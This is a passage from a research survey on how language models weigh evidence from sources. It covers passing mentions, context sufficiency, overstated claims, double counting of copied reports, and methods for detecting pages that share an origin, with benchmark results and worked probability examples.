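Wikipedia's deletion debates seem to offer ready-made judgments about depth of coverage. As *WiDe-analysis* (2024) describes, an editor nominates an article for deletion, others argue for a week, and an administrator announces the decision. Many of the arguments are about whether the references cover the subject properly.

In *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025) collected 18,528 debates from English Wikipedia and trained models to predict which of eight outcomes, such as delete, keep or merge, each debate reached. Their best model had an F1 score of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, which fell to 0.57 when they hid the editors' explicit votes.

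These models had only the debate as input, without the references. If an editor writes that every source is a passing mention, a model can predict deletion from that comment without being able to recognize a passing mention. The scores therefore don't show whether a model could judge notability from the sources.

The outcomes are also doubtful labels for depth. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites earlier research that divided editors into "inclusionists", who tend to vote to keep articles, and "deletionists", who tend to vote against them, so a verdict may depend partly on which editors take part. The labels on individual comments can be unreliable too. *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?* (2023) quotes a comment that dismisses the references as "just a big table of names". A classifier classed this as a vote to delete, as most readers would, but the dataset records it as a vote to keep.

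Editors' comments in a debate may be more useful than its outcome. A test builder could collect the comments that call a particular source a passing mention, open each source, and have two new labelers judge it without seeing the debate.

### Whether the text is enough to answer

In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues tested whether retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. They call a text sufficient if a reader could construct a plausible, definite answer from it. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is on topic for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it isn't sufficient. It would be if the text added that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

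Researchers labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched the labels 93 percent of the time. Checking whether the known correct answer appeared in the text matched them 81 percent of the time, but a live system can't use that method because the correct answer isn't available in advance.

The models often answered when the text was insufficient, and having some text seemed to make them more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84 percent of questions without retrieved text and 52 percent with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from declining every question to declining 19 percent. Some of the extra answers were right, and the models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly despite insufficient text. They could guess on yes-or-no questions or fill gaps with facts learned in training. In a cited answer, the model may attach such a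 fact to a page that only mentions the subject, and a test of correctness won't catch this.

Sufficiency depends on the question, which makes it a sensible way to judge passing mentions. One sentence can be enough to answer a question about someone's birthplace but not one about their career. But a text can also meet the definition when its answer is false, as long as the answer is plausible. A press release that calls the company's chief executive "widely respected" would be sufficient to answer whether people respect the chief executive.

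*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) has a score that testers could borrow. For a given text, it compares how likely the model is to begin the answer with how likely it is to abstain:

score = log P(start of the answer) − log P(abstain)

A positive score means the model leans toward answering. A tester could add a profile to the prompt one paragraph at a time, record where the score turns positive, and compare that point with where human readers think they know enough.

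### Claims that are too strong for the passage

A passage may support a modest claim but not a slightly stronger one. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether models notice the difference, using a benchmark called ForceBench. Each item pairs a cited passage with two claims, one that the passage justifies and one that goes a little too far. For example, a passage reports a trial in children with convulsive status epilepticus, a kind of prolonged seizure, and the stronger claim is about status epilepticus patients in general. In other pairs, the stronger claim changes "may" to "will", an association to a cause, an old figure to a current one, or a range to an exact number.

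The benchmark tests models as graders of citations, not as writers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash each scored both claims in 198 pairs. A grader fails a pair if it gives the stronger claim an equal or higher score. With an ordinary instruction to judge support, the four models failed 47.2 percent of the time. When told to consider how strong a claim the passage justifies, they failed 24.5 percent of the time. With irrelevant criteria in the instruction, they failed 50.9 percent of the time, so the improvement didn't come just from a longer list of criteria.

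The average gap in score between the two claims was five times larger for the models than for a count of the words that claim and passage share. The word count failed on 32.8 percent of pairs, which seems better than the models' result with the ordinary instruction. But ties count as failures, and a grader choosing between "fully", "partially" and "not" supported can easily give both claims the same grade.

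Wang and colleagues chose passages where overstatement was easy to construct, so the failure rates don't measure how often real answers overstate their sources. The study also excludes source authority and the combining of several sources. Still, changing the claim while keeping the passage fixed is a good way to test passing mentions, because they usually support a narrow claim but are easily read as supporting a broader one.

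### Three texts about one researcher

Suppose a search for the invented researcher Marta Quill returns three texts. The first is a 1,700-word conference program with this entry: "Marta Quill, senior lecturer, University of Aldmere: How small dams trap sediment. Hall B, 14 May, 10:30." The second is a 1,150-word newspaper article about a dam removal that quotes her once: "The first winter will wash most of the mud out to sea," said Marta Quill, a sediment researcher at the University of Aldmere. The third is a 1,500-word magazine profile in which two other researchers assess her method for dating river mud, and one disputes it.

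| Measure | Conference program | Quotation | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the words | 1% | 2% | 80% |
| Distinct facts about Quill | 4 (job title, employer, subject of the talk, its time and place) | 2 (employer, field) | 24 |
| Summaries that would mention Quill, out of five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis of Quill's work | None | None | Yes |
| Depth label | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The measures give consistent results for the profile but conflicting results for the program and the newspaper article. The program contains twice as many facts about Quill as the article, but Quill takes up a larger share of the article's text and is more likely to appear in a summary of it. A builder who required at least three facts would count the program as substantive coverage and reject the article, although both are passing mentions.

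A grader looking for analysis can also mistake the quotation for substantive coverage because it contains an expert judgment. But that judgment is Quill's own and is about the river. The article would be evidence about what will happen to the mud, so a question about the mud would need its own depth label.

If the university's press office had written the profile to announce a prize, only the row for analysis would need to change. The profile could have the same length, the same 24 facts and the same place in all five summaries, but leave out the dispute over the dating method.

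A tester could turn the example into a direct test by giving a model one text at a time and asking where Quill works and how other researchers regard Quill's method. The model should answer the first question from any of the three texts, but the second only from the profile. As in the ownership test, the publisher's name should stay the same throughout, and the tester would need many subjects and texts.

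### When a passing mention is enough

A single line may be enough evidence for a date, a job title or an employer. For example, the conference program is a better source than the profile for the time of Quill's talk, and a model that rejected the program for lack of depth would give the user a worse answer.

The model must still claim only what the line supports. The program shows that the organizers planned for Quill to speak on 14 May, but the talk may not have taken place. It gives the title Quill held when the program went to press, which may be years before the user asks. A short mention can also leave doubt about which Marta Quill it refers to, though here the model can check the employer listed in the program against the other pages.

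Problems arise when the model uses a single quotation to characterize the person quoted. An article that quotes Quill once about a dam supports the claim that Quill spoke to a newspaper about it, but not that Quill is a leading authority on dams. Ten more articles with one quotation each would mainly show that reporters know how to contact Quill.

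## Testing whether models count copies as confirmation

When several pages agree, a model has to decide how much evidence each additional page adds. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating a table reversed models' source preferences, though the repetition should have added nothing. Other cases are harder because two reports can share part of their origin and still each add some evidence. In these cases, a tester has to work out the right answer before judging the model's answer.

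### What three agreeing reports are worth

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and every report on such claims is right 65 percent of the time. One report in favor makes the odds 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.857 to 1, and three independent ones make them

1.857 × 1.857 × 1.857 ≈ 6.4

That is a probability of about 86.5 percent, while three copies leave it at 65 percent.

Many real cases fall between copying and full independence. Suppose three reporters separately phone the same witness on a bad line and ask whether a bridge was closed. If the witness is wrong, all three reports will probably be wrong. But each reporter may also mishear, and a second call helps correct that error.

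Shao, Rezaei and Kamali calculate the right answer for cases with this structure in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026). They fix each report's accuracy at 65 percent and vary the correlation between reports from the same source, which measures how much more likely one report is to be right when another is. At a correlation of 0 the reports are independent, and at 1 they are copies. The table applies their figures to the witness, for three reports that agree.

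| Correlation | Witness is right | Each reporter mishears | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 3 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 65% |

Take the correlation of 0.3. If the bridge was closed, all three reporters can say so because the witness was right and they all heard correctly, or because the witness was wrong and they all misheard:

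P(three reports say closed, if it was closed) = 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387

If the bridge was open, the witness has to be wrong for accurate reporters to say that it was closed:

P(three reports say closed, if it was open) = 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.135

Starting from even odds, the probability that the bridge was closed is 0.387 / (0.387 + 0.135), or about 74 percent. This is equivalent to 1.70 independent reports, because 1.857^1.70 gives the same odds of about 2.87 to 1.

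Extra reports add less and less evidence. At a correlation of 0.3, the second adds about half as much as an independent report and the third less than a fifth. A hundred more reporters could not raise the probability above 74.9 percent, because the only doubt left would be whether the witness was right. If two reporters say yes and one says no, the three together count as exactly one report at any correlation below 1, since two opposite reports from the same source cancel out.

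A simpler formula covers numerical estimates. If k estimates have normally distributed errors with the same spread, and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ, the estimates together are worth this many independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of the estimates' average, which is the variance of one estimate divided by this factor. It would suit three laboratories that measure a pump's electricity use with meters from the same faulty batch. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, three estimates count as 1.875 and 1.364 independent ones, respectively, slightly more than the 1.70 and 1.27 for true-or-false reports.

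The gap widens as reports accumulate. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula levels off at 3.3 independent estimates, but however many reporters call the witness, their reports are together worth less than 1.8 independent ones. A builder who applied the formula to a true-or-false claim on fifty pages would still overcount the evidence.

### Agreement can't show whether reports are copies

A model often receives several matching reports with no information about where they came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule based on the reports alone can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. With three agreeing reports, the right probability is 65 percent if they are copies and 86.5 percent if they are independent. Any single answer will therefore be off by at least 10.75 percentage points in one case or the other.

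The model can find a sensible compromise if it knows how common copying is. Three copies always agree, while three independent reports that are each right 65 percent of the time all agree only 32 percent of the time. If half of all sets of three reports are copies, about 76 percent of the sets that agree are copies, and an agreeing set is right 70 percent of the time. Agreement among weak sources is therefore a sign of copying, and identical wording is a much stronger one.

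A fair test has to include a clue that the sources have a common origin, such as matching text, a shared trial registration number or a note about where the material came from. Without one, a tester can't say that a model should have recognized the copies.

### When the prompt states how reports are related

Shao and colleagues asked models for the probability that a claim was true in each of 2,976 cases. Each case had two sources with three reports each. The prompt stated everything needed to calculate the answer: the starting probability, the accuracy of the reports, the correlation, and which reports shared a source.

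The strongest models can do the arithmetic. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in all but one. In a separate check, Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a verbatim copy or a paraphrase of another. Both models correctly treated the copy and the paraphrase alike, with answers that differed by at most 0.0006.

Other models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three agreeing copies as worth roughly 2.9 independent reports instead of 1. It also valued three independent reports at 3.9, so part of its error was a general overreaction to evidence. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave the three copies weights of about 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna underreacted, often repeating the starting probability from the prompt. These weights are approximate because the formula used to estimate them doesn't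 closely fit the weaker models' answers.

Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better model or more reasoning made the difference. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told the models to answer without any working. On 998 of the cases, the number of Haiku's answers within 0.001 of the exact probability fell from 375 to 75. This suggests that writing out its calculation had helped Haiku, though the two runs also happened at different times.

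Shao and colleagues also tried replacing the exact correlation with one of four verbal levels. Opus then matched the exact probability in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in only 435, which is unsurprising because they no longer had the numbers needed to calculate it. Both models still gave less weight to agreeing reports when the description said the reports depended more on each other, but web pages rarely include even a verbal description of this dependence.

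### Eighty false claims about invented people

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models a more realistic problem, with news reports and no stated correlation. They wrote 80 false claims about people who, like the subjects of the SMeL Test, don't exist. Each model judged every claim true or false after reading one or more reports from invented outlets. Without any report, no model accepted more than 1 percent of the claims.

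The four models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), phi4 (14 billion), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of claims each model accepted. The last column shows how a model that judged independence correctly would respond, compared with its own response to one report.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
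| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% | (starting point) |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% | Same |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% | Same |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% | Same |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% | Same |
| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% | Same |
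| Three copies, with a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% | Same |
| Three copies, with a false note that they are independent | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% | Same or slightly higher |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% | Somewhat higher |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% | Same |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 counted copies as confirmation. When one report became three copies, Llama changed its verdict from false to true on 52 claims, and phi4 did so on 55. Neither model changed a verdict from true to false.

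Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from the same outlet, so it was responding to the number of outlet names. Phi4's acceptance rose from 21 to 62 percent with copies from one outlet and to 90 percent with three outlets, so it responded to both repetition and outlet names. Neither repetition nor the number of outlet names is a good sign of separate reporting, because several outlets can reprint the same agency story.

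Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, which left too little room for the test to measure how much copies add. That is the only reason its result looks steadier, at 93 percent for one report and 100 percent for three copies.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to do better when it must choose between true and false, but that forced choice hides much of its reaction to copies. Its acceptance rate rose only from 64 to 76 percent, with 22 answers changing from false to true and 12 from true to false. When Metales and colleagues also allowed the answer "Unsure", it accepted 11 percent of the claims after one report and 59 percent after three copies.

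The "Unsure" option also changes how to interpret the effect of the one-source note. In the true-or-false version, Gemini Pro accepted 76 percent of claims without the note and none with it, although it accepted 64 percent when given a single report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. But when "Unsure" was available, Gemini Pro chose it for every claim with the note and for 89 percent of claims with one report. That answer is close to correct, so some of the apparent overreaction came from making the model choose between true and false.

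The notes had little effect on Llama and phi4. The table of origins listed each report's outlet and the number of the wire story behind it, with no guidance on what to conclude. It lowered acceptance more than the notes did for Llama and Flash, but it also had little effect on phi4.

Rewording the three versions differently made Gemini Pro accept every claim. Some increase in acceptance is reasonable, because reporters who work separately don't produce identical text. But a program can reword an article in seconds, so different wording is only weak evidence of separate reporting. When a note described the three versions as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance dropped to 36 percent, while Flash and phi4 still accepted almost everything.

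Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain this for phi4, which accepted 93 percent when seven of the ten reports were about unrelated claims. Phi4 sometimes ran out of space before giving a verdict, but excluding those cases raises its acceptance rate with ten copies only from 50 to 61 percent. Perhaps ten identical texts looked suspicious. Phi4 and Gemini Pro were also less likely to accept a claim when three identical reports carried the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News, rival organizations that would not normally publish the same text. Testing only ten copies would have underestimated the effect of three.

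The percentages are shares of claims, not probabilities, so a model's acceptance rate can jump when its confidence in many claims rises only slightly, from just under to just over 50 percent. The models also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had only the reports to go on. A low figure in the table is therefore not good in itself. A model that rejected every claim would score zero in every row but would be useless for reading news.

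The models' own knowledge partly protected them from false claims about real facts. With no report to read, Phi4, Flash and Gemini Pro accepted 6 or 7 percent of false statements about facts they knew, and after reading three copies of one, they accepted 16 to 31 percent. They resisted true updates to those facts in much the same way.

### Two papers from one trial

Cochrane reviewers count a clinical trial once, however many papers report it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do the same.

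One of their cases concerns the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency. The model first receives the main paper on a trial called STRIVE, then either a later analysis of STRIVE's data or the main paper on a separate trial, ARISE. The later analysis may well add useful detail, but only the ARISE paper adds data from new patients.

In the recognition task, the model receives both candidates and identifies which one is independent of the first paper. In the aggregation task, which takes place in a separate conversation, it receives one candidate and assesses the combined evidence, including whether the new paper is independent corroboration. A model that judges independence correctly would use both papers but call only ARISE independent corroboration.

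Krishna and colleagues ran this comparison for treatments of migraine, asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 recognized the independent trial in all ten attempts for each condition. But in the aggregation task, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts for each condition. It never counted exact repeats as new evidence, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used only verbatim copies.

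The small model Qwen3-4B also recognized all three trials, then made the same mistake in both cases where it gave usable answers. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B got only half of the recognition attempts right, a score a model could get by always choosing the first candidate.

For two further comparisons, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, Krishna and colleagues labeled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none in both comparisons, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral 3 8B went from five errors to none on lung cancer, but Qwen and Gemma kept making the mistake in every attempt. The result doesn't show whether the labels or the instruction helped, because the models received both together.

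A less worrying explanation is that GPT-5.5 took "independent corroboration" to mean any separate publication with a similar result. In the kidney disease case, a general rule about papers that share a study was enough to stop the error, which fits this explanation. The same rule didn't help Qwen. Even if the problem is partly about definitions, a user who reads that an independent study confirmed a drug's effect will assume the drug was tested on a second group of patients.

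The study includes only five direct comparisons of this kind. Repeating a prompt five times shows how stable an answer is, but not how common the mistake is across medicine. Many of the smaller models' answers also failed the format checks. All 550 of GPT-5.5's planned answers were usable, compared with only 395 of Llama's 550.

People also sometimes fail to apply what they know about independent sources. Psychologists and economists call the tendency to treat related information as independent "correlation neglect". In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil had people read sources that agreed with each other. For some participants, the shared conclusion went back to several primary sources, and for others it went back to only one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even when participants had just said that agreement among separate primary sources was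 more believable.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models often fail to act on their own checks in other settings too. Suppose a model has to calculate 4 × 28 + 15, and a calculator returns 137 instead of 127. The model can trust the calculator, reject its answer or redo the calculation. In logic problems with proposed answers, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the wrong answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

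Kawada and Kellis also found that evidence arriving in sequence had less effect than the sum of its separate effects. This discount is right for exact copies, which should add nothing after the first, but wrong for independent reports. If the third page moves a model less than the first, that doesn't show that the model has detected copying, so the test also needs a set of independent reports, which should keep adding weight.

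### Paraphrases compared with separate web pages

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) made this comparison with real web text. Its dataset, GroupQA, pairs 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 passages from web pages. For a sample of 200 questions, Naphade gave models up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer. The passages either came from different pages or were paraphrases of a single passage.

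| Model | Changed its answer, different pages | Changed its answer, paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often for the paraphrases than for the different pages. If the different pages contained independent evidence, the models should have changed their answers more often for those pages, and paraphrases after the first passage should have had no effect.

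With only one or two passages, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different pages than to the paraphrases, but this reversed as more passages were added. Repetition had less influence when the prompt already contained a passage on each side. Llama then gave more weight to different pages, although some smaller models still favored the paraphrases. A search that looks for opposing views might therefore reduce the effect of copies, even without detecting them.

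But the different pages were not necessarily independent, since several could have relied on the same study or press release. An automatic grader also rated about three quarters of the passages in GroupQA as weak evidence, and the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have made vague passages clearer. Either of these could explain part of the 6-to-12-point gap. The prompts also left out web addresses and dates, so a model could recognize shared origins only from the content.

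Naphade also found that models are poor at identifying which passages affect their answers. When asked to name the passage whose removal would change its answer the most, Llama 3.1 70B was right for only 26 percent of 200 questions. A more reliable way to test whether a copy influenced an answer is to remove the copy and ask the question again.

### Why results differ by model and wording

The models in these tests relied on different signs that sources were independent. Llama 3.2 responded to the names of outlets, Gemini 2.5 Pro to changes in wording, and GPT-5.5 to separate publications. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without any change in its ability to reason about evidence.

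In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found similar differences across 500 scenarios. Some models relied on a source's track record, while others responded more to shared origins, the time of an event or the order of the documents. Recognizing one of these cues and using it to answer were separate abilities, as in the study of clinical trials.

The way a prompt divides text also affects how much weight models give it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the content the same but changed which records counted as one piece of evidence. Wrongly splitting a group added 10 to 33 percentage points to its effect on the models' answers, and wrongly merging groups removed 9 to 32 points. A search system that cuts a long page into several passages may create the same problem if it presents each passage as a separate document.

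According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that notes about sources could weaken a model's response to distinct documents as well as to copies. The effect on distinct documents was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or only 1 to 3 percentage points near even odds. Still, a tester should include independent reports with an accurate note, to check that the model doesn't discount documents whenever a prompt mentions sources.

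Asking several models to vote doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same pages. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared one feed of information. The group accepted a rumor more than half the time, both when the majority decided and when a separate judge model reviewed the agents' reports, even though the judge could read the original material.

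## Detecting which pages share an origin

Software can compare ten agreeing pages with each other and with a larger archive before a search system treats them as ten sources. Comparing their wording finds most reprints but fails when someone has rewritten the text, so a builder also needs to look at the names and numbers in a page, the mistakes it repeats, and records outside the text.

### Matching overlapping word sequences

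The usual way to find reprints is to measure how many short word sequences two pages share. The program first removes boilerplate, the standard text a site puts on many pages. Otherwise, two unrelated articles can match because both end with the same disclaimer.

It then cuts the remaining text into overlapping sequences called shingles, often of five words. "The county closed the old river bridge on Monday morning" contains six of them, starting with "The county closed the old" and "county closed the old river". The Jaccard similarity of two pages is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles across the two. If another newspaper drops the word "morning", it keeps five of the six shingles, so the similarity is 5/6, or 0.83. If it changes "old" to "narrow", it keeps only one, and the similarity falls to 1/11, or 0.09. In a full article, changing one word affects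 only five shingles out of several hundred, but rewording every sentence changes nearly all of them.

Comparing every pair of pages directly is slow, since 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. MinHash speeds this up by reducing each page to a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every shingle a number that looks random, and the program keeps the lowest number on each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with 64 hash functions and uses the share of lowest numbers that match to estimate the similarity. At a true similarity of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.06. Locality-sensitive hashing then picks out pairs whose lists partly match, so the program can skip most of the others.

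Finally, the program joins pairs of pages that score above a threshold into copy chains. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one chain. A chain doesn't record which page copied which. If two newspapers each summarize a press release and a third copies one of them, all three may end up in the same chain.

### Copying in 200,000 news articles

Metales and colleagues used this method to measure how common copying is in the news. They sampled 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019, and compared the first 2,000 characters of each. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector linked 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 to 50.

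The true share of copied articles is probably higher. The sample contained only about 28 percent of the collection, so it often included only one article of a matching pair, and the method doesn't count reworded copies. Comparing the last 2,000 characters as well raised the share to 20.0 percent. This catches agency text that follows a locally written opening, but it also adds false matches from closing disclaimers.

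Metales and colleagues labeled 150 of the linked pairs by the relationship between the articles.

| Relationship | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Wire copy: both outlets ran the same agency story | 52 |
| Common ownership: newspapers in one group shared an article | 40 |
| Syndication: an outlet licensed a column or other non-agency content | 22 |
| Press release: both outlets reproduced the same announcement | 8 |
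| Aggregator: one site republished another outlet's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labeled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and for every pair they agreed with each other on whether one article depended on the other or on a common source.

Common ownership and syndication together account for more pairs than wire copy, so a program that searches only for agency names could miss much of the copying. The detector can link an article to a press release only if the release, or another copy of it, is in the collection, so the low number for press releases doesn't show that reporters seldom use them. Adding companies' announcements to the collection would help catch these cases.

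All 27 false matches came from boilerplate. When Metales and colleagues removed every line that appeared in at least 20 articles, they lost 7 correct links, but the share of correct links in the sample rose from 82 to 97 percent. The overall share of linked articles stayed at 18.9 percent.

A larger archive is more likely to contain both pages of a pair that share an origin. *Infini-News* (2026) describes an index of 1.3 billion news articles that deliberately keeps duplicates. A developer can search it for an exact sentence and look for the outlet that published it first.

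### Catching rewrites by their names and numbers

To find out what the detector misses, Metales and colleagues made two sets of copies from 200 articles. They edited one set as a newspaper might edit a news agency's story, by removing the dateline, the credit, the first line and the last 30 percent. The detector linked 92 percent of these to the originals. For the other set, they had phi4 paraphrase each story. The detector linked none of these rewrites, whose median similarity to the originals was 0.04. It also missed every rewrite by Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

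A rewrite usually keeps the names, dates and figures of the original, while a reporter who works separately tends to bring in new ones, such as another witness. Metales and colleagues therefore tested a measure called entity novelty. Let E(o) be the set of different names, dates, numbers and quoted passages in an earlier report, and E(r) the same for a later one. The novelty of the later report is the share of its items that are missing from the earlier one:

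N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

The program flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4.

Suppose an agency reports that the county engineer, Ruth Vance, closed a bridge over the River Lenn in Aldmere on Monday because it could no longer carry 40 tonnes. The report contains five items: Ruth Vance, River Lenn, Aldmere, Monday and 40 tonnes. Three later reports might compare with it like this:

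| Later report | Items also in the agency report | New items | Novelty | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's rewrite | All five | "two months" | 1/6 = 0.17 | Yes |
| A reporter's separate account | Ruth Vance, Aldmere, Monday | A bus driver, a union, 1931, 600 vehicles | 4/7 = 0.57 | No |
| A newspaper's version of the agency story | All five | A councillor, a school, Thursday, 12 minutes | 4/9 = 0.44 | No |

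The program is right about the rewrite and the separate account. It misses the newspaper's version, even though all of that version's information about the closure came from the agency.

In the experiment, a randomly chosen model-written rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report 98 to 99 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the rewrite. At the threshold of 0.4, the test flagged 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. TF-IDF, a much older measure that compares pages by their distinctive words, separated the two groups about equally well.

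These rewrites were fairly easy to detect because the models had been instructed to keep every name and number. When phi4 also had to add invented details, the test flagged 74 percent of its rewrites. The test also doesn't account for what is said about the names, so it treats "the minister confirmed it" and "the minister denied it" as the same.

### Why ordinary reuse is harder to find

Two researchers had also identified 63 pairs of articles that drew on the same source, such as a wire story that a newspaper had rewritten. The entity-novelty test flagged only 11 of them, or 17 percent. As in the bridge example, a journalist who rewrites an agency story often adds names and figures.

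Counting shared shingles worked better on these pairs because some reporters had kept long passages of the original. It ranked a same-source pair above an independent pair 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 63 percent for the entity tests. All these pairs had a similarity below 0.2, far under the detector's threshold, so it may help to group articles by event first and then use a much lower threshold within each group.

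Comparing meaning instead of wording catches rewrites but can also group independent reports of the same event. Sentence embeddings turn text into lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. Liu and colleagues wrote 96 sets of four product texts, each set based on a single advertising brief. MinHash identified none of the sets, while embeddings grouped all of them correctly. But the texts followed fixed templates, which made them easier to group. Metales and colleagues found that, in real news, independent reports of an event scored nearly as similar to an original article as rewrites of that article did.

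In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to trace reuse across languages. They compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with 237,551 articles it had received from 15 foreign agencies, looking for similar sentences in articles from the same date. They found 8,432 matches but discarded 4,428, more than half, because the Slovenian article came before the foreign one arrived and so couldn't have reused it. Similar sentences on the same day are therefore weak evidence of copying.

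For each remaining sentence, Kuntur and colleagues kept only the earliest foreign article as the likely source. This left 1,087 matches, of which only 4.4 percent were one-to-one. In the rest, at least one of the two sentences also matched others, which suggests that the journalists merged and condensed their material. The researchers report reuse in 52 percent of the Slovenian articles, but their table lists matches in 387 of the 1,037, or 37 percent. Borrowed sentences appeared mostly in the middle and at the end of articles, so a detector that reads only the opening will miss many.

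### Mistakes in common

Some sites share data without sharing any sentences. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for copying by examining shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same correct answer but will rarely make the same mistake by chance. The table shows their example, in which five sources name the employers of five computer scientists.

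| Scientist | Source 1 (all correct) | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
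| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3.

To see how much one shared mistake reveals, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that one of two sources copies from the other, and that a copier takes 80 percent of its values. Each source is wrong 20 percent of the time when it works alone, and there are 100 equally likely wrong answers. The probability that two independent sources give the same wrong answer is

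0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004

If one copies from the other, the probability is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.16

The shared mistake is therefore about 400 times as likely with copying as without it, which raises the probability of copying from 20 to 99 percent. A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely with copying, so it raises that probability only to 23 percent.

A program needs the right answers to recognize mistakes, but it can't reliably find those answers by voting until it has identified which sources copied. Dong and colleagues solve this by alternating between estimating the answers and estimating who copied. In the example, the program at first gives an 87 percent probability that sources 1 and 2 are linked, because they agree on three scientists. This drops to 18 percent once those three answers look correct, while the probabilities of links among sources 3, 4 and 5 stay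 at 97 percent or more. The program then gets every employer right except Carey's, which it also corrects when it gives accurate sources more weight.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71 percent of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83 percent, and also considering the stores' accuracy and the similarity of the lists raised it to 89 percent.

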